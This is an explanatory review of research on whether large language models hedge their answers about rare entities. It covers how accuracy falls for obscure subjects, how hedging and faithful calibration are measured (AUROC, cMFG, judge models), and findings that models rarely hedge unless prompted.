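# How language models hedge, or fail to hedge, on questions about rare entities

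## What does it mean for a language model to hedge, and what is a rare entity?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, one word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and many people use them to look things up. The models get many facts right, but they make more mistakes about people, places and works that few writers have mentioned, and a wrong answer can read exactly like a right one. When people might be wrong, they often hedge with phrases such as "I think", "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". Researchers study whether language models use these phrases where errors are likely, and how developers could get them to do so.

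Take the question of when somebody was born. For Barack Obama, a current model will give 4 August 1961. Jerome Messam, who played Canadian football, is harder. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, had twenty language models list the facts they could give about a sample of Wikipedia subjects, and one model put Messam's birth on 20 February 1984. The reference text gives 2 April 1985. That output was a bare list entry. A chatbot that has to answer in a sentence has roughly four ways to go:

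| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain | Jerome Messam was born on 20 February 1984. |
| Boosted | Jerome Messam was definitely born on 20 February 1984. |
| Hedged | I'm not sure, but I believe Jerome Messam was born on 20 February 1984. |
| Abstaining | I don't know when Jerome Messam was born. |

The plain, boosted and hedged replies all make the same false claim. A wrong claim without a hedge is a confident error, so the plain and boosted replies each count as one. Abstaining avoids the error, but it also withholds guesses that would have been right.

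### Hedges, boosters and plain answers

George Lakoff introduced the term "hedge" to linguistics. In *Hedges* (1973), he began by objecting that logicians treat every declarative sentence as simply true or false, when ordinary statements are true to a degree. Hedges are the words that adjust that degree. In the definition that Vlasyan quotes, their function is "to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". In "A penguin is sort of a bird", the hedge "sort of" places penguins near the edge of a category without expressing any doubt about them.

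Lakoff's definition also includes words that make a statement firmer. Later linguists called these boosters and shifted attention from the content of a statement to the speaker's commitment to it. Ken Hyland's *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge* (1998) examined both in 56 research articles from eight disciplines. Work on language models mostly uses this later sense, in which a hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim and a booster ("definitely", "I'm certain") strengthens it. Both are "epistemic markers", a term for any expression of how sure the speaker is, and a plain answer contains neither.

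Words that look like hedges do not always express doubt. In *You Should Probably Read This*, Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024) give the example of a doctor who tells a patient "I think you need surgery immediately". They read "I think" as a sign of an uncertain diagnosis, but the doctor could just as easily be softening bad news, and they grant that such expressions depend on context. Their list of hedges even includes "clearly", which they say writers use to cover unsupported claims.

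Hedging phrases in a chatbot's reply don't always express doubt about the answer. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) collected replies from models told to express uncertainty. One reply opened with "As of my last update" before giving the year Mexico last reached a World Cup quarter-final, a phrase that only indicates how current the information is. Another began "I'm not certain which 'Right Now' you are referring to", which expresses doubt about the question, since several songs have that title. A simple count of hedging phrases would record both as doubt about the answer.

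### What makes an entity rare

An entity is anything with a name, such as a person, river, film or company. A rare entity is one that seldom appears in the text a model learned from. Attention to entities is very uneven. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) found in *The Chronicles of RiDiC* that 81 rivers, 0.2% of those with an English Wikipedia page, drew a third of all page views for rivers in 2024. Researchers call the many thousands of others the long tail. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) extend that term to facts that are specialised, cultural or tied to a particular time, which can be rare even when every name in them is famous.

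Outsiders can seldom count mentions directly, because most companies do not publish their training text. They instead use a proxy, usually called popularity. The easiest measure to get is the number of views of an entity's Wikipedia page. Another is the number of language editions of Wikipedia that have an article on it. Where the training text is public, researchers can count the documents that mention an entity, but this can be slow. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, needed about three weeks on a 128-core machine to find the named entities in 2.1 terabytes of text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses public text, on a smaller scale, and counts how often each entity's name and aliases occur in an indexed corpus.

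These measures can differ considerably. Braslavski and colleagues compared views of English and Chinese Wikipedia pages and found correlations of 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for car models, but only 0.16 for natural disasters. They concluded that the measures are not interchangeable. *Think Before You Link* (2026) distinguishes unpopularity from rarity. Its task was to match names in text to the right Wikipedia entry, and performance fell more steeply for entities with few language editions and little structured data than an analysis by page views would suggest. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines six counts, including page views and article length.

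Test-makers need a reference text to check answers against, so they drop subjects that have none. Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, lists more than 400,000 rivers, and fewer than one in ten has an English Wikipedia page. Braslavski and colleagues also removed rivers with very short pages. Their "tail" still includes the River Yare in England, which is fairly well known. In most experiments, "rare" therefore means rare among things that have a decent encyclopedia article, and results for truly obscure subjects may well be worse.

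### Why accuracy falls with rarity

Kandpal and colleagues took trivia questions and counted, for each, the training documents that contained both the subject and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The count is rough, since in a sample of 300 such documents that the team read, a third held enough to answer the question and another 27% held something relevant. Still, accuracy rose sharply with the count. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten matching documents and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand.

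Counting documents that mention the subject predicted accuracy less well than counting documents that mention both the subject and the answer. When the two appeared together in fewer than five documents, the frequency of either one alone did not track accuracy. A famous person can have an obscure birthplace, which popularity measures don't capture.

To test whether rare questions are simply harder, the team trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice. Before the second run, they deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had once had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those with few, which the model had mostly got wrong anyway. The team also found that people did best on the rarest questions, but this is weaker evidence because those people had the relevant Wikipedia text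 in front of them.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a dataset used in much of the later work on hedging. It has about 14,000 questions, generated from Wikidata entries with templates such as "Who was the director of ...?", each with its subject's page views attached. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 35% of them correctly. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3's best version scored 19%, while the open model GPT-Neo scored 16% with 20 billion parameters and 15% with 6 billion. Larger models did much better on popular subjects but hardly any better on these. Some kinds of question were exceptions because a model could guess the answer, since a person's name often suggests their nationality.

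Both teams doubted that larger models would solve the problem. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy still fell from popular to moderately popular to obscure entities.

That forecast now looks wrong about the storage of facts, though. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated storing a fact from being able to produce it. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply the answer when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could usually answer each of four differently phrased questions about the fact without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of late 2025, had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts in the test.

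| Gemini-3-Pro | Most viewed fifth of pages | Least viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts it could produce directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |

So most of the gap between rare and popular facts now lies in recall. Letting the model write out intermediate reasoning before it answered raised recall of rare facts by 20 points and of popular ones by 11, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. These facts come from Wikipedia and are probably among the best-represented in any training text. The storage figures would surely be lower for facts about a local councillor with no article. But when a recent model gives a wrong date for a minor footballer, its parameters may well contain the right one.

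Accuracy also declines for rare entities in longer answers. Braslavski and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, then had a second model split each answer into single facts and check them against Wikipedia. The river's own page supported 74% of the facts for well-known rivers and 50% for obscure ones. GPT-5 gave nearly as many facts about obscure rivers, averaging 27 against 30 for well-known ones. Part of the drop comes from the checking, because an obscure river has a short page that may not cover a true statement. With other Wikipedia pages added as evidence, the gap shrinks to 66% against 53%. River lengths are a cleaner test because Wikidata records them as numbers. GPT-5's typical error was 51 km for famous rivers and 99 km for obscure ones, although the obscure ones are generally shorter.

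A model can also keep its accuracy up by stating less. Giordano and Razniewski told models to return an empty list for any subject they did not know. Models are usually more accurate about popular entities, but under this instruction sources supported 69% of GPT-5.4's statements about the least popular entities and 62% of those about the most popular. GPT-5.4 also covered less of the sources' information about the least popular entities than about the most popular. The open model DeepSeek V3.2 followed the usual pattern, with 48% of its statements supported for the most popular entities and 37% for the least popular. The researchers also asked about 100 entities that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 made claims about 22 of them, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout made claims about 91.

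### Two things a hedge could match

The literature offers two criteria for when a model should hedge. They are easy to confuse because they usually lead to the same decision.

One standard for hedging is that the wording should match the chance that the answer is correct. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) called this linguistic calibration in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*. For example, if readers take "probably" to mean 70%, about 70% of the claims a model marks with "probably" should be true. BlenderBot, the Facebook chatbot they tested, was far from calibrated. It answered 29% of trivia questions confidently, and only 14% of those answers were right.

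The other is that the wording should match the model's own uncertainty, whatever the truth happens to be. This is faithful calibration, the standard Yona and colleagues proposed. To measure the uncertainty they ask the model the same question 20 more times and count the answers that contradict its original claim:

intrinsic confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ answers sampled)

"Hawaii" does not contradict "Honolulu", so a vaguer answer costs nothing. They then compare this number with decisiveness, which is how likely the claim seems to a reader who judges by the wording alone. For a reply that makes one claim:

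faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose a model gives a date for Messam's birthday, and 12 of the 20 further answers give a different date. The model's intrinsic confidence in its answer is then 0.4. Stating the date without a hedge, which has a decisiveness of 1, scores 0.4 for faithfulness, while a hedge that readers would take to mean "40% likely" scores the maximum of 1.

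Yona and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how the two standards differ. In it, a model has learned a falsehood from conspiracy forums, say that the moon landings were staged, and gives that answer all twenty times it is asked. Its intrinsic confidence is 1, so faithful calibration requires it to state the claim plainly. Linguistic calibration requires a heavy hedge because the claim is false, even though the hedge would misrepresent the model's confidence.

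Mallen and colleagues noticed that when a type of question has few possible answers, models often give the most common one, such as "red" for a colour, and this could happen with rare entities. A model that answers "red" every time is perfectly consistent but has no information about the subject, so answering without a hedge would be faithful to that consistency and often wrong.

Yona and colleagues prefer the faithful standard for a practical reason. To hedge by correctness, a model must be able to tell its true claims from its false ones, and models are worst at this where hedges matter most. A model that cannot tell them apart would have to hedge everything equally, which doesn't help a reader. Its own inconsistency, however, can always be measured. I find this argument only partly persuasive, because a reader who asks for a birthday wants the correct date. Mielke and colleagues had also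 already shown that correct and incorrect answers can be told apart to some extent. They trained a separate predictor on BlenderBot's internal activity, and it predicted whether an answer would be correct much better than the chatbot's own wording did.

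## How do researchers measure how sure an answer sounds?

Both standards compare an answer's wording with either the chance that the answer is correct or the model's own consistency. To make either comparison, researchers need a number for how sure the wording sounds. Some count hedging words, some sort replies by hand, and many now use a second language model to rate the wording.

### Counting hedge words

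Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, measured what they called "in-dialogue uncertainty" by counting the words in a reply that appeared on a list of hedges. The list came from *A Lexicon-Based Approach for Detecting Hedges in Informal Text* (Islam, Xiao and Mercer, 2020), which studied human conversation. The team counted hedges in replies from Meta's Llama 2 models, which they had not asked to hedge.

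A useful count of hedge words would be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. To check this, the team used AUROC, which measures how well a signal separates two groups. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more hedge words than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1, and a useless one scores 0.5. For models trained with human feedback, the hedge count averaged 0.53 across five sets of questions, barely better than chance. A measure of how much repeated answers differed in meaning averaged 0.69 on the same questions, so the models' behaviour did carry some information about errors.

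The hedge-word count was better at identifying questions that have no answer, such as "What color iPhone did Einstein prefer?", with an AUROC of 0.75. Replies to these questions contained 4.79 hedge words on average, compared with 1.67 for answerable questions. Wrong replies to answerable questions averaged only 1.92. A question about Jerome Messam's date of birth is answerable, so the relevant AUROC for rare entities is the weak 0.53.

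Counting hedge words has some faults. A long reply has more room for hedges than a short one. Counting from a list also ignores context. The word "about" weakens the claim in "about 50 km long" but not in "a film about a river". Counting also treats weak and strong hedges alike. Yona and colleagues made a similar objection to coding answers as either hedged or unhedged, because that puts "I'm almost sure" in the same class as "I have no idea".

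### Coding by hand

People can take context into account. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open models and sorted the replies into three levels:

| Level | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Hedged | "I think", "might" |
| Qualified | "likely", "generally", and any plain statement |
| Assertive | "definitely" |

Two of the researchers coded the replies, and both coded the same 359 so that they could compare results. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Their first attempt reached 0.498. They then re-read the definitions, coded the replies again and reached 1.0. The first figure is probably a better measure of how much two careful readers differ when they haven't just reviewed the definitions.

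Their codes did little better than the word count. Wrong answers carried a hedge 24.7% of the time and right answers 11.1%. When a signal has only two values, AUROC follows directly from such rates:

AUROC = 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.57

The full three-level code gave 0.56.

### Scoring decisiveness with a judge model

Yona and colleagues wanted a finer scale, so they used a language model as a judge. They gave Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, a question and an answer, and asked it to extract the claim and score the claim's decisiveness from 0 to 1.

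The instructions included a few scored examples, all about the television series *Criminal Minds*. An answer that begins "I think" and names season 6, episode 2 gets 0.8. An answer that offers "either the first or second episode" gets 0.5 for each episode. The second answer has no typical hedging word, so a word list would probably miss its uncertainty.

To check the judge, the team rewrote 100 answers to include a hedging phrase. They then compared the judge's average score for each phrase with the probabilities people had given such phrases in a survey. The two generally agreed, though the team gave no correlation for this test. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scores of a later judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a correlation of 0.88 with averaged human ratings on short texts. Agreement was weaker on long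 texts.

A high correlation only shows that the judge and the human raters rank answers in roughly the same order. A judge that scored every answer 0.2 too high would still correlate perfectly with people. But the faithfulness formula subtracts the model's confidence from the judge's score, so a constant error in the score distorts the result.

A single number also can't show the range of probabilities a phrase can cover. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* that people use "high confidence" for a range, perhaps 80–100%, and that this range varies from person to person. They instead represent each phrase as a probability distribution. "Maybe", for example, could be a distribution that peaks at 0.5 and falls off on both sides.

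Measured calibration also depends on whose distributions the researcher uses. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o propose 12 phrases and a distribution for each, and models were better calibrated when measured with these than with distributions fitted to a survey of people. The survey is the more relevant test for readers, however, because they interpret a chatbot's words in their own way.

### Estimating intrinsic confidence

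Intrinsic confidence is one minus the share of 20 repeated answers that contradict the claim. Yona and colleagues leave out the "one minus" when they describe the measure in prose, which would reverse the scale. Liu and Cohan (2026) make the same mistake in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*. The formulas in both papers are correct and give a confidence of 1 when no answer contradicts the claim.

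Twenty samples give a fairly rough estimate of confidence. If a model would contradict its claim half the time, the measured confidence will typically be within about 0.11 of 0.5, so the difference between 0.4 and 0.5 on a single question means little. Averages over hundreds of questions vary much less.

The treatment of refusals is more worrying for rare entities. A judge model decides which answers contradict each other, and under its instructions, a reply that avoids the question contradicts nothing. Suppose a model gives a date of birth once, then declines to answer all 20 times it is asked again. Under this rule, its intrinsic confidence in the date is 1, though most people would call that model very unsure.

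Liu and Cohan use the same kind of estimate to measure how confident a model is when it uses a particular hedge. For "perhaps", for example, they average the model's intrinsic confidence across every sentence in which it uses the word. A model might use "perhaps" whenever its confidence is around 0.9. That would mislead a new user, but a regular user could learn that the word signals high confidence in that model's answers.

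Across 13 models and 11 datasets, the researchers found little evidence that it would be worth learning what each marker means. The averages for different markers were close together. The ranking of the markers appeared stable across datasets mainly because the researchers had included unhedged sentences as a separate category. Without that category, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for the open model Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these models, whether a sentence is hedged is a much more dependable signal than which hedge it uses.

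### From one answer to a score for a model

Faithfulness is one minus the gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence. If a reply makes several claims, Yona and colleagues average the gaps.

Here are three invented answers with one claim each:

| Answer | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama was born on 4 August 1961. | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Jerome Messam was born on 20 February 1984. | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
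| The River Yare might be in Norfolk. | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The Messam answer loses points because it lacked a hedge it needed, and the Yare answer loses points because its hedge was too strong. The three scores average 0.68.

A plain average depends heavily on which questions the researcher asks. Adding seven more answers like the one about Obama raises it to 0.91, although the model hedges no better. For this reason, Yona and colleagues prefer a conditional average, cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation). They divide the confidence scale from 0 to 1 into ten equal bins, average the faithfulness scores within each bin, and then average across the bins. All eight Obama-like answers fall into the top bin and together count only once, so if we ignore the seven empty bins, the score stays at 0.68.

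A model that never hedges scores 0.5 on this measure. Its decisiveness is always 1, so for an answer with intrinsic confidence v:

faithfulness = 1 − |1 − v| = v

cMFG gives every level of confidence equal weight, and the average of v from 0 to 1 is 0.5. A plain average would instead equal the model's mean confidence. A model with a mean confidence of 0.8 would score 0.8 without ever hedging.

Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores the model's confidence. They say a random level of decisiveness scores 0.5 too, but that is only true if decisiveness jumps between the extremes of 0 and 1. If it varies evenly across the scale, the score is about 0.67. Using the same hedge every time can do better still. For a constant decisiveness d:

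cMFG = 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) ÷ 2 = 0.5 + d − d²

| Wording of every answer | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Light hedge | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Moderate hedge | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Heavy hedge | 0.5 | 0.75 |

So a model could open every reply, including the one about Obama, with a phrase that readers take to mean 50%, and still get a cMFG of 0.75. The best score in Yona and colleagues' experiments, on PopQA and on real search questions, was 0.70. They also plotted decisiveness against confidence and found only a weak relationship. A cMFG between 0.5 and 0.75 means little without such a check.

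Gani and colleagues found that a model's confidence often stays within a narrow range, which leaves many bins with few answers or none. Their variant, cMFG*, gives steadier estimates by averaging only over the range the model uses, but this changes the score a model gets for never hedging. If a model's confidence always lies between 0.8 and 1, that score is about 0.9. For example, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly hedged on olympiad mathematics, with an average decisiveness of 0.97, and scored about 0.91. cMFG* scores are therefore not comparable with cMFG scores.

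### Calibration and discrimination

Faithfulness doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. Researchers use calibration and discrimination to compare how sure answers sound with whether they are correct, and a model can do well on either measure while failing the other.

Calibration is measured over groups of answers. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence are true. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers group its answers by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. This average is called the expected calibration error, and a score of 0 means perfect calibration.

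AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, show how this differs from calibration with a model that always gives its confidence as 60% and is right 60% of the time. Suppose it answers ten questions, six of them correctly. All ten answers fall into one group in which confidence equals accuracy, so the calibration error is 0. But there are 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the two answers in each pair have the same confidence, so AUROC is 0.5 and a reader can't use the confidence to tell which four answers to check.

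Now take a model that claims 90% confidence in its six right answers and 80% in its four wrong ones:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for all ten answers | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the six right, 80% for the four wrong | 0.38 | 1 |

This model is badly overconfident, but readers can identify every error from its confidence numbers. Its developers could fix the calibration by replacing "80%" with a much lower number. Replacing numbers can't help the first model, because it gives the same number to right and wrong answers.

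Readers asking about rare entities usually need discrimination, because the same hedge on every answer doesn't help them judge any particular date. Yona, Geva and Matias report that confidence signals from language models mostly reach an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. These signals mostly come from a model's probabilities or repeated answers. Unprompted hedges do far worse, with Tomani's team finding an AUROC of 0.53 and Sadi's team 0.56.

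### How the choices change the results

The measured rate of hedging can depend a good deal on what counts as a hedge. Sadi and colleagues report that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. But they put "likely" in the "qualified" level, together with plain statements, and 73.2% of wrong answers fell into that level. In ordinary usage "likely" is a hedge, so the share of wrong answers with no hedge must be somewhat lower than 75.3%. It is hard to judge how much lower, because the published percentages do not separate answers that use "likely" from plain statements.

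How coders classify refusals and requests for more detail matters even more. Sadi and colleagues asked each question twice, the second time with its subject removed, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" Many replies asked which chief the user meant. Both coders made the same mistake of marking most such replies as wrong answers, so their agreement on correctness was high, with a kappa of 0.853. The team later moved 247 replies into a separate category for abstentions.

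Those replies often contain phrases such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to". The reported percentages imply about 518 wrong answers, about 128 of them hedged. If all 247 replies had stayed among the wrong answers and the coders had treated each as hedged, the hedged share would have roughly doubled, from 25% to about 49%.

Yona and colleagues' judge gives "I don't know" a decisiveness of 1.0, the same as a plain answer. The team avoids this problem by leaving refusals out of its averages. But models refused about 1% of questions under the ordinary prompt and 10% when the prompt told them to hedge if uncertain. The averages for the two prompts therefore cover slightly different sets of questions, and the missing ones are probably among the hardest.

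The prompt also has a large effect on how often models hedge. The models never hedged when Yona and colleagues used their ordinary prompt, which asked for an answer of at most one sentence. Sadi and colleagues did not ask for hedges either, and their request for concise answers may have discouraged hedging. Liu and Cohan told models to use a marker when uncertain, so their results show how models hedge on request but are little evidence of how often they hedge without being asked.

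The prompts in *MetaFaith* (2025), which include telling a model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty, raised average cMFG by up to 0.30 compared with no hedging instruction. Some of that gain could come from hedging everything a little more, since a constant hedge can raise the score from 0.5 to 0.75. Liu and Cohan's results partly support this explanation. When they tried a similar prompt on four models, the average confidence behind different markers became more alike in every case. Gani and colleagues found that such prompts made almost no difference to the faithfulness of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

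Measured calibration also depends on how researchers ask for confidence. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its confidence on science exam questions. The model's calibration error was 0.18 when it gave a probability and 0.07 when it chose a phrase, although its accuracy was almost the same.

Finally, there are several ways to estimate what a model's confidence is. Gani and colleagues scored two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, on mathematics, science, law and other reasoning problems. They compared the decisiveness of each model's written working with three estimates of its confidence, and obtained these cMFG* scores:

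| Source of the confidence estimate | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal activity | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Probabilities of the words it wrote | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Resampling | 0.66 | 0.67 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B is ahead on the first two estimates and very slightly behind on resampling. Small differences in faithfulness between models may therefore depend as much on the choice of estimate as on how the models hedge.

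## Do models hedge more when the subject is obscure?

Models probably don't hedge much more when the subject is obscure, unless prompted to. Many decline to answer more often as subjects become more obscure, but declining is different from giving a hedged answer. Most studies either count the two together or count only refusals. The clearest test of hedging alone used a question set with many rare entities and found no hedges.

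### Hedging and estimated knowledge

The nearest thing to a yes comes from Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. They wanted to estimate how much a model knows about an entity before it writes anything. They gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the entity's name, and recorded its internal activity at the end of the name, in three neighbouring layers about three-quarters of the way through the network. This activity is a long list of numbers, z. A small separate program, called a probe, turns the list into a score:

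score = σ(θ · z)

Here θ is a list of weights, one for each number in z, and σ maps the weighted sum to a score between 0 and 1. The researchers adjusted the weights of this probe, which they named KEEN, until the score came as close as possible to the share of questions about each entity that the model answered correctly. Their data covered 3,472 subjects from PopQA, with about five questions each. For entities the probe had not seen in training, its scores correlated with accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 across six models.

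They then calculated how often two of these models, Pythia 12B and the chatbot Vicuna 13B, hedged on questions about each entity. The fraction of hedged answers was higher for entities with lower KEEN scores, so both models hedged more often on entities they seemed to know less about.

But most of what they counted as hedging was something else. A reply counted if it contained any of twelve phrases:

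| What the phrase does | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no answer | 4 | "I don't know", "nobody knows" |
| Asks for help or more detail | 6 | "clarify your question", "can anyone help me" |
| Expresses doubt | 2 | "I'm not sure", "I'm not entirely sure" |

Only the two expressions of doubt on the list could easily introduce an answer, and they can also stand alone as refusals. The list does not include "I think", "I believe" or "probably". The result therefore mainly concerns abstention and requests for clarification.

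Part of the relationship also follows from the set-up, because a reply of "I don't know" counts as wrong. If a model abstains on most questions about an entity, its accuracy on that entity will be low, and a good probe trained to predict accuracy will give the entity a low score. Comparing abstention with accuracy on only the questions the model tried to answer would be more informative.

### Popularity is a coarse guide to knowledge

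Gottesman and Geva sorted entities by a model's estimated knowledge of them rather than by popularity, and the two can differ a lot. The correlation between an entity's Wikipedia page views and a model's accuracy on it was between 0.25 and 0.32, depending on the model, so page views accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Vicuna 13B, for example, correctly answered 71% of the questions about *Attarintiki Daredi*, a 2013 Telugu-language film, and 63% of those about *Iron Man 3*, a worldwide hit from the same year. There were only a few questions per film, so one more right or wrong answer could reverse that order, and this kind of noise lowers every correlation in the study.

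These correlations probably understate how well popularity predicts accuracy, because they use raw page views and a few famous pages have enormous counts. The researchers also tried a logarithmic scale, on which going from 100 views to 1,000 counts as much as going from 100,000 to a million. For biographies written by Vicuna 13B, this raised the correlation between popularity and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.65, almost equal to KEEN's 0.66. KEEN's correlation was still higher on the short questions.

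Averaging results by popularity works well for showing that accuracy falls with rarity, as the earlier studies did. It is less suited to judging a model's hedges, because any group of obscure entities will include some that the model knows well. If a model hedged only where it lacked knowledge, its hedging would be less strongly related to popularity than to knowledge.

### No hedges on PopQA

Yona and colleagues measured hedging in the answers themselves. Their questions came from PopQA, which covers many rare entities, and Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. They left out ambiguous questions so that any uncertainty would come from the model's knowledge. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and three sizes of Google's Gemini.

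The researchers tested each model with the ordinary one-sentence prompt and three longer versions of it. The first longer version added an instruction to be less specific if unsure of the details, and the second added an instruction to hedge if uncertain. The third added four worked examples to the instruction to hedge, two giving a confident answer plainly and two giving an uncertain answer with a hedge. The researchers chose the examples separately for each model and averaged the results over three random selections.

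The models never hedged under the ordinary prompt on either set of questions. Sorting the replies by popularity was therefore unnecessary, since the rate of hedging was zero for famous and obscure subjects alike. The models' answers were not always consistent, though. Even the most confident model had an average intrinsic confidence of only about 0.8 on PopQA, so roughly one in five of its repeated answers contradicted the original.

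These are the cMFG scores for how well the wording matched each model's confidence:

| PopQA | Ordinary | Less specific | Hedge | Hedge, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Ultra | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

| Natural Questions | Ordinary | Less specific | Hedge | Hedge, with examples |
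|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Gemini Ultra | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Scores under the ordinary prompt are slightly above the 0.5 expected of a model that never hedges, probably because few answers had very low confidence, which leaves the lowest bins nearly empty. The fairest baseline for each model is therefore its own score under the ordinary prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.57 on Natural Questions is no improvement over that baseline, since it got the same score without hedging at all.

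Gemini Ultra's 0.70 on PopQA is the only large gain, and it disappeared when the researchers added worked examples. Even in two of the best combinations of model and prompt, decisiveness was only weakly related to confidence. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently, and stated others plainly even though they kept changing them. Liu and Cohan saw much the same problem in newer models. They also found that larger models used each hedge at a more consistent level of confidence, but were no better at using different hedges for different levels.

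The instruction to hedge raised the cMFG scores of Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 Turbo more on PopQA than on Natural Questions. This doesn't establish that the models hedged more because PopQA's subjects are more obscure. The two sets also differ in how their questions were written and what they ask about, and a model can raise its cMFG just by hedging everything a little.

### When the prompt offers "unsure"

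*Head-to-Tail* compares popular and obscure subjects directly, but it measures abstention instead of hedging. It ranks entities by popularity and divides them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. For titles in the film database IMDb, where popularity means the number of user votes, the popular group has 767 titles, the middle group has 4,113 and the rare group has about 7.5 million. Hardly anyone has heard of most titles in the rare group.

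The team used each question template equally often for all three groups, so the groups differ in popularity but not in what the questions ask. The prompt requested as few words as possible and told the model to say "unsure" if it didn't know. It included two examples, one about the capital of China and one about the capital of "Wernythedia", an invented country, with the answer "unsure". These are the percentages of wrong and "unsure" replies from five of the sixteen models, all from 2023, with correct answers making up the rest:

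| Model | Wrong: popular | Wrong: middle | Wrong: rare | Unsure: popular | Unsure: middle | Unsure: rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 15.9 | 36.3 | 46.9 | 65.1 |
| ChatGPT | 17.2 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 53.3 | 63.5 | 80.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 38.6 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 55.0 | 62.8 | 70.0 | 31.0 | 28.4 | 25.3 |
| LLaMA 33B | 72.8 | 78.7 | 88.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

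GPT-4 and ChatGPT answered "unsure" far more often about rare entities, partly because there were more questions they couldn't answer. But even among the questions it failed to answer correctly, GPT-4 more often said "unsure" rather than giving a wrong answer when the entity was rare (80%) than when it was popular (61%). On the questions they failed, Llama 2 70B's "unsure" rate fell slightly, from 64% for popular entities to 59% for rare ones, and Vicuna 13B's fell from 36% to 27%.

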